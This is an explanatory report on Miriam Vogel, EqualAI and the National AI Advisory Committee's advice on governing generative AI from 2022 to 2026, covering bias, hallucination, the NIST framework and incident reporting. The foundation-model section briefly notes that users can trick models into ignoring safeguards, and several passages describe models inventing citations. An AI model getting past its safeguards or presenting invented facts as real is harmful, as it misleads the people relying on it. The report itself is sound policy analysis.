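# Miriam Vogel's views on governing generative AI after ChatGPT

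## Who Miriam Vogel is and how she first responded to ChatGPT

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer and the president and chief executive of EqualAI, a nonprofit that advises companies and policymakers on AI governance. From 2022 until 2025 she also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the US president and the White House on AI. She held both posts when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of what she has said since is about what companies, officials and ordinary users should do with generative AI.

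ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request. It runs on a large language model, which its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and this lets it write and answer questions. Foundation model is a broader term for any model that developers train on broad data and others, often at different companies, can adapt to many tasks. Because a language model produces likely text without checking each fact, it can present false information as true, such as a citation to a court case that never existed. Such output is usually called hallucination. Bias, the problem Vogel had worked on longest, is systematic error that treats some groups of people worse than others, as when a hiring program marks down applicants because past managers rarely hired people like them.

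### From civil rights policy to EqualAI

Vogel came to AI from law and government. She began as a federal clerk in Denver and practised entertainment law in Los Angeles. According to the D.C. Bar's speaker biography, *Miriam Vogel*, she also served in the White House under two administrations and as associate deputy attorney general at the Department of Justice. In early 2024 she told Kimberly Nevala, host of a podcast for the software company SAS, that she had led President Obama's Equal Pay Task Force and worked for Sally Yates, a senior Justice Department official, on implicit bias training for federal law enforcement. When EqualAI was forming, she said, the harms of AI looked like ones she knew from the workplace: "similar issues with similar solutions in this new medium of AI."

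EqualAI was already operating in February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT's release, when it published a message from a new executive director who wrote of taking up the role with excitement and concern (EqualAI, 2019). Its purpose was narrower then than it is now. An earlier biography, the Brookings Institution's *Miriam Vogel*, describes that purpose as reducing unconscious bias in AI and promoting responsible governance. EqualAI's *Our mission is to work with companies, policy makers and experts* called the organisation "AI net-positive" and set out five steps for companies: support a more diverse supply of coders, hire and promote fairly, examine the data behind an AI system, test the system routinely, and bring in testers from groups that the developers had left out. EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, which carries the present description, puts governance frameworks, AI literacy and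 public trust first and does not mention bias.

EqualAI's undated *Membership* lists seven member companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), M&T Bank, PepsiCo, SAS, Starbucks, Verizon and Priceline. Companies can join at three levels, and those at the top level help to establish a certification. All members promise to champion responsible AI governance and to follow good practice when testing their systems. The board is also mostly corporate. EqualAI's *Leadership*, also undated, lists executives from Salesforce, SAS, the Motion Picture Association and LivePerson, a company that sells chat software to businesses.

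Less information is available about EqualAI's funding. According to a press release in EEJournal, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave a grant towards its AI literacy work. Impala's *EQUALAI INC*, a charity profile, lists revenue of about $543,000 for the 2024 filing year and an operating budget of about $823,000, and reports that no funder supplied half or more of the revenue. These figures are a rough guide to size, because ChatGPT wrote the summary and Impala warns that it may contain errors. The profile describes EqualAI's mission more bluntly than EqualAI's own publicity does, as promoting "the common interest of companies that create or use artificial intelligence systems." EqualAI, then, draws its members from the businesses whose conduct Vogel wants to change. This gives her access to them, and it is a reason to read EqualAI's publications as advice from an interested party.

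Her podcast, *In AI We Trust?* (Vogel, 2021), serves a wider audience. It began with a trailer on 2 March 2021 and had reached episode 124 by the end of April 2026. Georgetown Law's *Institute Tackles AI Ethics with U.S. Rep. Yvette Clarke & Roger McNamee* (2021) records that she launched it with Mark Caine of the World Economic Forum at an event the law school hosted. In each episode she interviews people from government, business, universities or civil society, with the stated aim of demystifying AI. She spoke of demystifying AI again in the spring of 2023, when the subject was ChatGPT.

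### The National AI Advisory Committee

Vogel held public office on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress told the secretary of commerce to set up in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, provides the committee's staff support. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* lists the committee's subjects under the act, which include American competitiveness, the workforce, accountability, legal rights and international cooperation.

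In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed 27 people, with Vogel as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. A year later Vogel put the number at 26. Twelve of the original 27 worked for companies, including Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA, AWS and Anthropic, and seven worked for universities. The other eight, including Vogel, came from nonprofits, foundations, a trade association and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. The full group first met on 4 May 2022.

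NAIAC is an advisory committee with no power to regulate. Its reports go to the secretary of commerce and then to the president, with copies to committees of Congress, and nobody has to act on them. Vogel read the mandate strictly. When a member of the public asked in 2023 whether the committee had considered repealing Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, she said this was a matter for legislators and so outside the committee's remit.

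Biographies disagree about whether Vogel still chairs NAIAC. Global Data Innovation's undated *Miriam Vogel* describes her as the current chair. NIST's *Draft Agenda NAIAC Meeting January 28 2025* (2025) is firmer evidence, listing her as the chair closing the meeting, and FedScoop's report of the same meeting also gives her that title. The D.C. Bar's biography for a 2025 conference calls her a former chair, as does the ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, which mentions her book of October 2025. She therefore left the post during 2025, after 28 January, most likely in the spring, when her three-year term would have ended. By July 2026, NIST had no further meetings scheduled and gave out the names of current members only on request.

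### The NIST framework

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary, and NIST cannot penalise a company that ignores it. An organisation that adopts it takes on four kinds of work, which NIST calls functions:

- **Govern.** Leaders set the rules for AI, decide who answers for its risks and train staff. This function runs through the other three.
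- **Map.** The team writes down what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. It may decide at this point not to go ahead.
- **Measure.** The team tests the system before release and keeps testing it in use, for accuracy, safety, security, privacy and harmful bias among other things.
- **Manage.** The organisation ranks the risks it has found, chooses which to reduce, avoid, pass on or accept, and prepares for failures, including how to switch the system off.

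A bank that wanted a chatbot to answer customers' questions, for example, would put a named executive in charge and list the likely users, including people writing in a second language. It would measure how often the chatbot misstates a fee and check whether it does so more often for some customers than others. If the errors were serious, the bank might send questions about loans to human staff, and it might withdraw the chatbot if the error rate rose past a set limit.

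Vogel was an early and consistent supporter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. She called it "law agnostic and user friendly", and said that a company following it would have to ask, "Who could you be harming? For whom could this fail?" She also wanted other countries to use it. NIST had drafted most of it before ChatGPT came out, and did not add a companion document on generative AI until July 2024. When Vogel was recommending the framework in the spring of 2023, it was a general method that did not yet cover the particular faults of generative AI, especially hallucination, in detail.

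### What she said about ChatGPT in April 2023

Her fullest early remarks on ChatGPT come from a panel in Washington on 26 April 2023, the day after NAIAC discussed its first draft report in public. The transcript is the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023). Cameron Kerry, the moderator, said he had never seen so many online questions for a public event at Brookings. Vogel began by saying that she and the other panellists were speaking in their own capacity, so her comments on ChatGPT reflect her own views, not the committee's.

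Vogel's fellow panellists were Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS, Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou and Reggie Townsend of SAS, who all served with her on NAIAC. EqualAI lists Gonzales and Townsend as board members and AWS and SAS as corporate members, but the lists are undated and do not show whether those ties existed at the time. The audience asked the harder questions that day.

Vogel first described the good that AI already did, citing video calls during the pandemic, satellite navigation, and Gmail finishing her sentences, sometimes wrongly. She then said AI could also be a weapon, because "lines of code and iterations of code can undo decades of progress" without the person responsible knowing it. Nearly the same image appears in EqualAI's mission text. So in her first months of talking about ChatGPT, she was still applying the account of discrimination that her organisation had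 worked out for hiring programs and similar tools.

On ChatGPT, she added an argument about access. Most people would never become programmers and did not need to, she said, but everyone had to understand something of a technology the economy was coming to depend on. She also wanted more people involved because bias or other harms can enter whenever a person deals with an AI system, from the first idea onwards, but that person may also notice them, and a wider range of people will notice more. She said that "study after study" showed that more diverse teams built better AI, but did not name one.

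Until recently, only a privileged few could create an AI system. Vogel thought large language models had changed that because "now the language of coding is English or whatever language you ..." A teacher or a shopkeeper could describe what they wanted in ordinary words and get something useful back. This was a hopeful view, and it was only partly about building AI systems. Someone who instructs a chatbot in English still has no say over the data its makers chose or the tests they ran, where much of the bias arises according to EqualAI's own guidance.

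As an example, Vogel described using ChatGPT to show her daughter, who had an essay to write, what a well-framed answer looked like. She regenerated the answer several times so her daughter could see there was more than one good response. Then she challenged her daughter to find the flaws because, she told the audience, "you can't rely on it, you can't copy and paste." Vogel doubted it was fair to expect teachers to learn this new technology overnight, but thought they would find ChatGPT less threatening once they saw it as supporting their work.

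A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely options, so the same request can produce a different essay each time. On the same panel, Sivasubramanian described this behaviour as a reason for caution and added that even the people who build large language models probably cannot explain why one gave a particular response. Vogel used the variation as a teaching tool. A child who has seen four different answers to one question is less likely to treat any of them as authoritative.

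Her position was that people should use the tool and check what it produces. She still held it in 2024, when she told Nevala, "Abstinence is not an option," with school districts as well as companies in mind. Checking is harder than the story of the essay suggests, though. An attentive reader can spot a weak argument just by reading, but can't tell an invented citation from a real one without looking for the source. Vogel did not describe that step, which takes time and knowledge that many users lack.

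An audience member said that early users knew they were proceeding at their own risk, but that people would accept the output at face value as the tools spread. The questioner asked whether the provider or the user should then be responsible for disinformation. Townsend replied that the draft report did not explicitly address this, and spoke of existing laws and public education. Alan Raul of the law firm Sidley Austin asked whether anyone was responsible for collecting examples of concrete harms such as hallucinations and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Vogel did not name anyone and instead discussed which laws already applied, an argument she later developed much more fully.

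She took a similar message to business audiences, having already given the Brookings panel four reasons why companies should care about trustworthy AI. In early May she spoke at a conference on AI and analytics that the Wharton business school helped run. Knowledge at Wharton described her accompanying interview as being about using responsible governance to get the best from the technology. She had also told the Brookings audience that generative AI would be one of NAIAC's priorities for the coming year, and that the committee could not wait for a second annual report before offering more advice.

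## How the National AI Advisory Committee responded to generative AI, 2023 to 2025

The committee that Vogel chaired published its first report, addressed to President Biden, in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. The introduction mentions generative AI and large language models, but neither term appears in the title of any action. Ten of the actions fall under trustworthy AI, and most of those concern government administration, such as filling vacant White House posts and making someone responsible for AI at each agency. The other actions deal with research, the workforce and cooperation with other countries. Half of the committee's first year had passed before ChatGPT appeared, and its five working groups were based on subjects that Congress had chosen in 2020.

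Vogel and the vice chair, James Manyika, signed the report's cover letter, which makes it the part closest to her own view. They wanted governance to start by assessing the benefits and harms of a system in a specific use, for a specific group of people. Developers and users would then decide whether and how to proceed. This approach suits a hiring program, which does one job, but it is harder to apply to a foundation model, because the developer releases it without knowing most of the ways people will use it. The letter does not address this difficulty.

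By the committee's later count, four members argued in the report for a different approach, based on rights. Data & Society, a research institute whose executive director sat on the committee, republished their joint statement as *Member Perspective*. In it, the four welcomed many of the recommendations but objected that the committee had dealt with immediate tasks and left its values unstated. They had pressed it to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, and thought that merely referring to the Blueprint was not enough. They wanted civil and human rights to come before "corporate concerns" and Congress to pass laws, beginning with data privacy.

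The four also said the report had neglected AI in criminal justice; the use of software to hire, monitor and fire workers; and AI in care, schools, public benefits and housing. In their letter, Vogel and Manyika conceded the criminal justice gap and said a new subcommittee on law enforcement would address it. The larger disagreement remained, because the report's first action was to promote the voluntary NIST framework and the four wanted binding duties for companies.

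In June 2023 the committee reorganised. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists nine new working groups, including one on the safety of generative AI. Members also began meeting in public almost every month and issuing short papers between annual reports, as Vogel had said in April they would have to. On 3 August they heard Percy Liang of Stanford University and Joelle Pineau of Meta on open-source generative AI, and in September they heard a panel on copyright.

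### The working group's guide to foundation models

The new group on generative AI produced *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (Clark, Danks and colleagues, 2023), a long set of questions and answers current to 28 August 2023. It explains how the models work, where they fail and what developers can do about those failures. Five of the group's six members worked for companies that build or sell AI: Anthropic, Salesforce, Microsoft, DataRobot and AWS. The sixth, David Danks, was a professor. Vogel was not a member. The paper is a non-decisional document, meaning that it explains a subject and makes no formal recommendation. Its disclaimer says the opinions in it are not those of the full committee, so they cannot count as Vogel's.

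The group attributes hallucination to how foundation models are trained. Training adjusts billions of internal values, and the resulting model stores patterns rather than a list of facts it can consult. It may confuse one name or number with another, or combine facts from several sources into a claim found in none of them. It may also invent material to fit the form of answer the user wants. If a user asks for evidence, for example, the model supplies authors and titles whether or not the works exist.

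Clark and colleagues described several remedies. Developers can train a model further on chosen material (fine-tuning) or tie its answers to particular documents (grounding). They can have several copies of a model check one another's work, or connect a model to a search engine or a database. They can also make it give a citation and a confidence score with each answer. This last remedy is weaker than it looks because models can invent citations, as the group had just noted, so a citation protects only readers who look it up.

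The group attributed bias largely to training data. Developers gather much of this data by crawling the web, which is full of stereotypes, and a model learns these along with the patterns of language. It may also amplify them. A general-purpose model can repeat the same bias across many tasks, while an older, specialised program would have limited the harm to one. The group thought that reducing bias required closer attention to the particular application than removing toxic language did. A list of banned words will catch a slur, but a remark that is harmless in a short story could be discriminatory in a letter to a job applicant.

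Responsibility is hard to assign because several parties shape what a user sees. Suppose a start-up licenses a model, fine-tunes it on medical leaflets and sells it to a clinic, where a nurse asks it a question the start-up warned customers not to ask. A wrong answer might stem from the model maker's data, the start-up's changes, the clinic's choice of product or the nurse's misuse. An open model, which anyone can download and alter, may pass through more companies along the way. The group concluded that naming the responsible party "can be challenging" and did not propose a rule. It suggested that makers might supply a model card, a short description of what a model does and where it fails, or write the permitted uses into their contracts. It warned that existing model cards, which developers designed for single-purpose systems, might need many changes.

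The safeguards in the paper fall at different points along this chain:

- **Model makers** can have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. They can also hire testers to provoke failures before release, a practice called red-teaming.
- **App developers** can write standing instructions for the model, limit what users may ask, and screen both questions and answers for biased, toxic or criminal content.
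- **Outside checks** include public benchmarks and tools that try to detect AI-generated text.

The group acknowledged that these measures had limits. Users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, detection tools make mistakes, and benchmarks test only the model, not the products built on it. The group also said that nobody outside the companies knew exactly how they filtered toxic content from their training data. It judged that organisations could apply the NIST framework to foundation models, but that the framework needed further evaluation for the risks specific to those models.

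NIST filled that gap in July 2024 with its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion to the framework. The profile covers twelve risks, including hallucination (which NIST calls confabulation), harmful bias, and problems with third-party components. It suggests actions for each. The working group had identified a real need, but it probably did not prompt the profile. NIST had set up its own public working group on generative AI in June 2023, two months before the FAQ, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write the profile.

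### Which of those limits still hold

Several of the limits that Clark and colleagues recorded in summer 2023 no longer apply. They wrote that a text model could handle tens of thousands of words at once, and leading models now handle hundreds of thousands. They also wrote that a model could not ask for clarification and would not normally remember a user's text at the next log-in. Chatbots now ask questions when a request is unclear and carry information from one conversation to the next, though usually by saving notes and adding them to later requests, without changing the model itself. The group wrote that text models did not seem able to run on a phone, but small ones now do. It also called models inconsistent at mathematics, and AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

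The group's warning about hallucination still applies. Models continue to make errors that look like correct answers, although the best ones do so less often than in 2023.

### Models that were not the most advanced

In July 2023, several technology companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available. The committee thought this left out the systems most people could access. That October, NAIAC's formal recommendation *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) named three types of risk from those systems. People might obtain dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, or private information, such as a home address or a trade secret. The systems might also produce harmful content quickly, either because someone wanted disinformation or because the model hallucinated. The members stressed that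 the size of these risks was largely unknown.

The committee recommended that, where a company keeps control of its model, the administration encourage it to extend the voluntary commitments to less advanced systems according to their risk, above all on independent testing and sharing what it learns. For models that anyone can use without constraint, the committee recommended that NIST work with universities, civil society and industry to develop test environments, tools and methods.

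Open models needed separate treatment because someone else can alter the code and strip out the safeguards after a tester has approved the original version. A useful testing method would therefore have to work across many variants of one model, and no such method existed. Private companies had the most experience of attacking generative AI to find its faults, but faced legal and technical obstacles to working with open models. Universities and civil society groups could work with the models more easily but lacked some of that experience. NAIAC did not ask for restrictions on open models, and it gave weight to their benefits for small companies and individuals who could not afford to build their own.

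### Existential risk, incident reports and safety

Also in October 2023, the committee addressed arguments over whether AI could threaten human survival. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) is two sentences long. It says that such arguments "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out AI's benefits. The statement concerns priorities, takes no view of how likely a catastrophe is, and gives no reasons. The FAQ from two months earlier was more informative, setting out the disagreement over likelihood, timing and resources without choosing a side.

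In November 2023 the committee made a more practical proposal. It asked the government to pilot a system through which developers, organisations that deploy AI, and users could report harmful events after a product's release, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). The proposal addressed the question about collecting examples of harm that Alan Raul had asked Vogel at Brookings seven months earlier.

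The argument for such a system is that testing before release has limits. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many harms depend on context and may appear only once people are using a product. Health care and transport have long relied on reports of this kind. Daniel Ho, a co-author, served on NAIAC, so the paper is more an insider's development of the idea than an independent endorsement. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* points out that private companies hold most of the information on how their systems perform in use. In the wider research literature, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the committee's 2023 work on how reports can reveal new risks.

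By May 2024 "AI safety" had become a common phrase in Washington, and the committee wanted it defined broadly. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) presents three findings the committee made after hearing two panels of experts. The first is that safety depends on the people and organisations around a model as well as on the model. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian with darker skin has made a technical error, but a language model can work exactly as its makers designed it and still produce an unsafe result, such as a convincing fraudulent email for a criminal.

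Second, the members found that the evidence was thin. Safety research made up about 2% of all AI research, and in May 2024 they described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative". Third, they found that developers and researchers were measuring too narrow a range of things. They cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do, rather than how people used it or its effects on society. The committee recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, cover all these concerns, and that the government fund the missing research. This was close to what the four members had wanted in 2023, when they asked the committee to investigate AI's effects on society.

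### Ten priorities for the Trump administration

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI the same day. On 28 January the committee voted for a draft report to the new administration. Its ten headings were the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business and nonprofits, governance, AI for the American people, and law enforcement. No heading was devoted to generative AI, bias or civil rights. The members presented their advice as a way to strengthen American competitiveness and cited Trump's first-term orders in support, including passages on civil liberties and privacy.

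The members repeated much of their earlier advice, including their proposal for a national AI literacy campaign. They wanted a version of the NIST framework for schools. On governance, they asked for legal authority and more money for the AI Safety Institute.

FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reports that Vogel said at the meeting that the committee wanted to "commend" the administration for addressing AI so early in its term. She hoped the recommendations would be "the start of a dialog with the administration's AI leadership." Her tone was conciliatory, though in November 2023 the committee had issued a statement supporting the order that Trump had just cancelled. An adviser to the president has to work with whoever holds the office, so her praise is weak evidence of what she thought of the new policy.

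### What the government did with the advice

The committee claimed a good deal of influence over Biden's order. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* set nine pieces of its advice beside matching passages in the order, and in an undated summary of its work NAIAC wrote that the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations." Some of the matches are close. The committee proposed a chief AI officer for each agency in May 2023, and the order required one five months later. The committee also suggested that at least three agencies try out the NIST framework, and the order told several to adopt it.

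Such matches do not prove that the committee's advice caused the government's actions, and in some cases the committee's own papers are evidence against it. The order's passage on a national research resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, credits a separate task force. On climate, the two match only loosely, since the committee wanted an international coalition and the order told the Department of Energy to widen its partnerships on computing. The claim of influence is weakest for the AI Safety Institute. The committee listed its December 2023 recommendation to implement the institute as one that the White House had since carried out, but it also dates the institute's launch to November, the month before.

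Some of these policies outlasted Biden's order. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), from GAO, the congressional audit office, lists a chief AI officer among the requirements for agencies as of July 2025. The research resource also survived, and the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) records that Trump's plan of July 2025 recommended building on it. The plan also called for a stronger federal response to AI incidents, which differs from the public reporting system that NAIAC had proposed.

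Policy on the scope of AI safety moved away from the committee's advice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists the centre's five areas of focus, which cover the adoption, security and protection of American AI and competition with China. None mentions bias or harm to society. NIST has also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium, ExecutiveGov reported. The action plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework that Vogel had championed.

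NAIAC still exists in law. In April 2025 NIST (2025) invited nominations for new members, and in September GAO counted the committee among ten federal bodies that oversee or advise on AI. NIST later said in another call for nominations that members might have to advise on subjects in Trump's action plan. But in July 2026 the committee had no meeting scheduled. By then the administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026), though NIST was still accepting nominations for this one. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Serving officials lead this separate body, whereas Congress designed NAIAC to bring in advice from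 outside the government.

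## What she told companies to change in 2023 and 2024

While NAIAC gave the government nonbinding advice, Vogel also advised companies as head of EqualAI. She thought most of them misunderstood their own position. In April 2023, she told the Brookings Institution audience that a firm might have sold the same goods for generations, but "you're probably now an AI company." She said executives who doubted this should ask their human resources department, which was probably using AI to help decide whom to hire.

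She repeated the claim in *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, her interview with Kimberly Nevala for Pondering AI. Companies often told her they did not need AI governance because they did not use AI. She sent them to their HR teams, and "100% of the time" they came back having found AI in use. The interview is undated, but Vogel must have recorded it between 28 March 2024 and July, because she mentioned that the White House had finalised its memo on AI in federal agencies, which happened on 28 March, and that a paper of hers would appear in July.

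Her 100% figure is anecdotal, since she did not say how many companies she had in mind. "AI company" is also a loose term for a business that rents a program to sort job applications and has no say in how it works. But the broad usage fits her argument that using AI brings responsibility just as building it does. She compared the situation to cybersecurity 15 or 20 years earlier, when many companies saw no need for a plan until they were attacked.

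The advice predates ChatGPT. A World Economic Forum (2022) article, which EqualAI's *Newsroom* lists as the work of its leadership, proposed that heads of HR tell management where AI was in use. Generative AI makes such an inventory harder to compile. A company that buys a hiring program has a contract and an invoice for it, but an employee can paste a customer's complaint into a free chatbot without anyone else knowing.

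### Four reasons to act

Vogel gave the Brookings audience four reasons for companies to care about AI governance. Employees do not want to be part of harmful AI, so a company that neglects governance may lose them. Litigation had started, and regulators were promising more of it. A company that builds a product with more kinds of people in mind can sell it to more people. The last reason, which she called the bottom line, was trust in the brand, because people who do not trust an AI product will not buy it.

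She had used two of these arguments before ChatGPT existed. In LivePerson's *Managing AI chatbots to be less discriminatory* (2022), she said that a company committed to responsible AI governance would have a broader consumer base and its customers' trust. She offered no figures at Brookings. Crouse (2023) reports in *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* that EqualAI later cited a Cisco study in which 65% of consumers had lost trust in organisations over their AI practices. The study is some support for her argument, though consumers who say they have lost trust may keep buying.

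All four reasons appeal to a company's self-interest, which makes sense because companies have no duty to follow her advice. They are weakest where preventing harm costs more than it earns. If a chatbot works badly for speakers of an uncommon language, the lost sales may be smaller than the cost of fixing it. A job applicant rejected by a program is not a customer and may never learn that AI was involved. Only the threat of litigation does much to protect that applicant, and it depends on someone bringing a case.

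### How bias enters and spreads

Vogel bases her explanation of bias on the idea that anyone who handles a system may introduce a fault or catch one. At Brookings, she called each point where a person handles the system a "human touchpoint" and included cyber intrusions among the harms that could enter there.

A hiring program shows how this could work. A manager decides what counts as a good candidate, an engineer picks the past records the program will learn from, a tester tries it out, and a recruiter reads the scores. If the company has rarely promoted women, its records will reflect that. The engineer may notice, especially after asking the questions on EqualAI's older website about how representative the data is, whether the model accounts for biases, and how accurate the predictions are. If the engineer misses the problem, the tester can still compare men's and women's scores, and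 the recruiter may wonder why the shortlist is all male.

Software can also spread one manager's prejudice beyond the people who apply to that manager. A program that has learned from the manager's decisions can apply the same preference to every applicant at every company that buys it, which Vogel called "scaling discrimination". The program's maker may not notice, because a program can pick up a preference for men from old records without anyone writing a rule to favor them.

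In March 2023 EqualAI (2023) launched an impact assessment tool to help organisations follow NIST's guidance on bias, and announced that its existing resources on reducing bias "can all be applied" to generative AI. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had similarly said the NIST framework should be "universally applicable to any AI technology".

Specialists disagreed about how far older methods would apply to generative AI. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, told NIST that impact assessments, red-teaming and collecting less data would work across different kinds of AI. Data & Society stressed in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) that generative AI was harder to map, measure and correct than earlier machine learning.

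The procedures probably carry over, but the measurements need more work. A hiring program gives each applicant a score, so a tester can compare two groups' average scores. A chatbot produces paragraphs, and the bias may lie in a colder tone or a less helpful answer, so testers have to decide what to count before they can compare groups.

### AI hygiene

By 2024 Vogel was calling the routine precautions she wanted "good AI hygiene". In the Pondering AI interview, she complained that AI passes through many hands, inside and outside a company, with "no clear standards for demonstrating how it was tested" or for whom. Two suppliers can both say they tested a product for bias after doing quite different things, and a buyer has no common measure for comparing them.

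The AI hygiene she recommends starts with naming a person who is responsible when an incident occurs, the rules need improving or money is short. She also wants the company to record what it tested and when, which uses the makers had in mind, and whom they built the system for. It can then ask her favourite question, "for whom could this fail?" If the makers tested a voice system only on young adults, for example, the company should worry that it could fail for older callers.

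Vogel supported something like a nutrition label for AI, but warned that testing a system once would not be enough, because the system changes and the information becomes outdated. She also asked who should be able to understand the label, since a school district needs a different explanation from a software buyer.

The Brookings panel had left open whether the provider or the user was responsible for disinformation. A year later Vogel gave an answer, at least for companies: "The user is the one who will be found liable." By the user she meant the organisation that uses the AI, which she said could not rely on another company's testing. Her example was a warning from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

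She was generalising from hiring, and a rule about hiring does not settle who is responsible when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. The NAIAC working group, which considered longer chains of suppliers, had found responsibility much harder to assign. Her rule also puts the burden on buyers, who usually know less than the maker about the training data, but it does give them a reason to demand test results before they sign.

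Vogel was less sure how to involve the people AI affects. When Nevala asked who did this well, Vogel said the field had not yet defined what doing it well meant: "Diversity of whom, and for whom, and for what?" She did not expect any company to work that out alone and wanted government and nonprofits to help.

### EqualAI's governance framework

EqualAI published its first white paper, *An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework*, on 5 October 2023. It co-wrote the paper with graduates of its Badge Program, a certification course for senior executives. According to Crouse, the graduates came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS, Verizon, SAS, PepsiCo, LivePerson and Northrop Grumman. They knew how large companies make decisions, but they were also writing standards for their own employers.

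The framework has six parts, which EqualAI calls pillars:

- **Responsible AI values and principles.** The company chooses principles that fit its existing values. EqualAI offers 11, including privacy, transparency, robustness, respect for individual rights and continuing human oversight of AI decisions.
- **Accountability and clear lines of responsibility.** One senior executive has final responsibility for AI governance, and a committee holds that person to account. The executive must be willing to make unpopular decisions.
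- **Documentation.** The company keeps a written record of its AI systems. Vogel's remarks on hygiene are a fair guide to its contents.
- **Defined processes.** Staff follow set procedures instead of improvising. The paper's advice that people should oversee AI and have the power to intervene fits here, as does its call for company-wide policies on data and privacy.
- **Multistakeholder reviews.** The company seeks opinions from outside the technical team, including from underrepresented and marginalised communities.
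- **Metrics, monitoring and reevaluation.** The company measures how its systems perform, watches them in use and revisits its earlier decisions.

EqualAI's most distinctive advice concerns employees. *EqualAI Releases a Report Containing Six Pillars of Responsible AI Use* quotes the organization as wanting all employees to feel they were on "the front lines of detecting potential harms". EqualAI also suggested linking pay and promotion to reducing AI risk, which gives staff a reason to report a problem that might delay a launch. It accepted that a company cannot reach zero risk, but it defined responsible AI as "safe, inclusive and effective for all possible end users", which no company could show it had achieved.

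The paper covers complex AI systems in general, whether a company builds or buys them, and Crouse points out that it does not single out generative AI. A company using another firm's foundation model therefore has to adapt the framework itself. The principles and the responsible executive can stay the same. Documentation changes most, because the company can record its own instructions and tests but must get the history of the training data from the model's maker, if the maker will share it. The maker has already made many of the important decisions before the company's reviewers get involved, so they can influence how the company uses the model but not how the maker trained it. The company's procedures need a step for handling the maker's updates to the model, and its metrics have to include false output as well as unequal treatment.

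Measurement remained difficult. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Vogel co-wrote, describes a 2024 EqualAI summit where companies met to share what they had learned about setting and evaluating metrics for AI governance.

Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) noted that more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and policy papers already covered this ground, and that EqualAI's paper might "simply add to the clutter." Vogel told Axios that the NIST framework helped companies put principles into practice, but "not all of the way". She also thought generative AI was moving too fast for companies to delay: "If you wait a year or two, it's too late." EqualAI's paper goes further than NIST on company politics, such as who should hold the top job and how to reward staff. But a 32-page paper by executives of very large companies may not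 be the obvious place for a small business to start.

### Hallucination and a retailer's chatbot

Vogel said little directly about hallucination. Her clearest remark was a warning at Brookings not to rely on ChatGPT or copy its answers. When Alan Raul raised hallucination there, she asked when an AI failure becomes a material breach of contract. In 2024 she told Nevala that people needed to understand when it was safe to rely on AI, but she didn't discuss invented facts in particular.

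Her method was built to find bias, so it can miss hallucination. Asking "For whom could this fail?" directs a company's attention to differences between groups. A company that checked only for unequal treatment would pass a chatbot that invents facts equally often for everybody.

This example, which is not Vogel's, applies her questions to both problems. An online furniture retailer buys access to a language model, gives it the store's returns policy and uses it to answer customers on its website.

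The retailer makes its head of customer service responsible for the chatbot, with a budget for testing and the authority to switch it off. The contract requires the model's maker to give notice of updates, but the retailer is still responsible to its customers for what the chatbot tells them.

The team lists the people for whom the chatbot could fail: customers who write in Spanish, blind customers who use screen readers, and people who do not know the trade name for a broken part. It invites some of them to try the chatbot before launch.

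**What was tested?** The maker has tested the model in general but has never seen the retailer's returns policy. So the retailer writes 200 questions with known answers and asks the chatbot each one in English and in Spanish. Suppose it gets 6 wrong in English (3%) and 22 wrong in Spanish (11%). The gap between the languages is a bias problem. The English errors matter too, because if one promises a refund the store does not give, it will mislead even customers fluent in English.

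Staff monitor the model by reading a sample of conversations each week, logging complaints and repeating all 400 tests whenever the maker changes it. They also check that customers who ask for a human get one.

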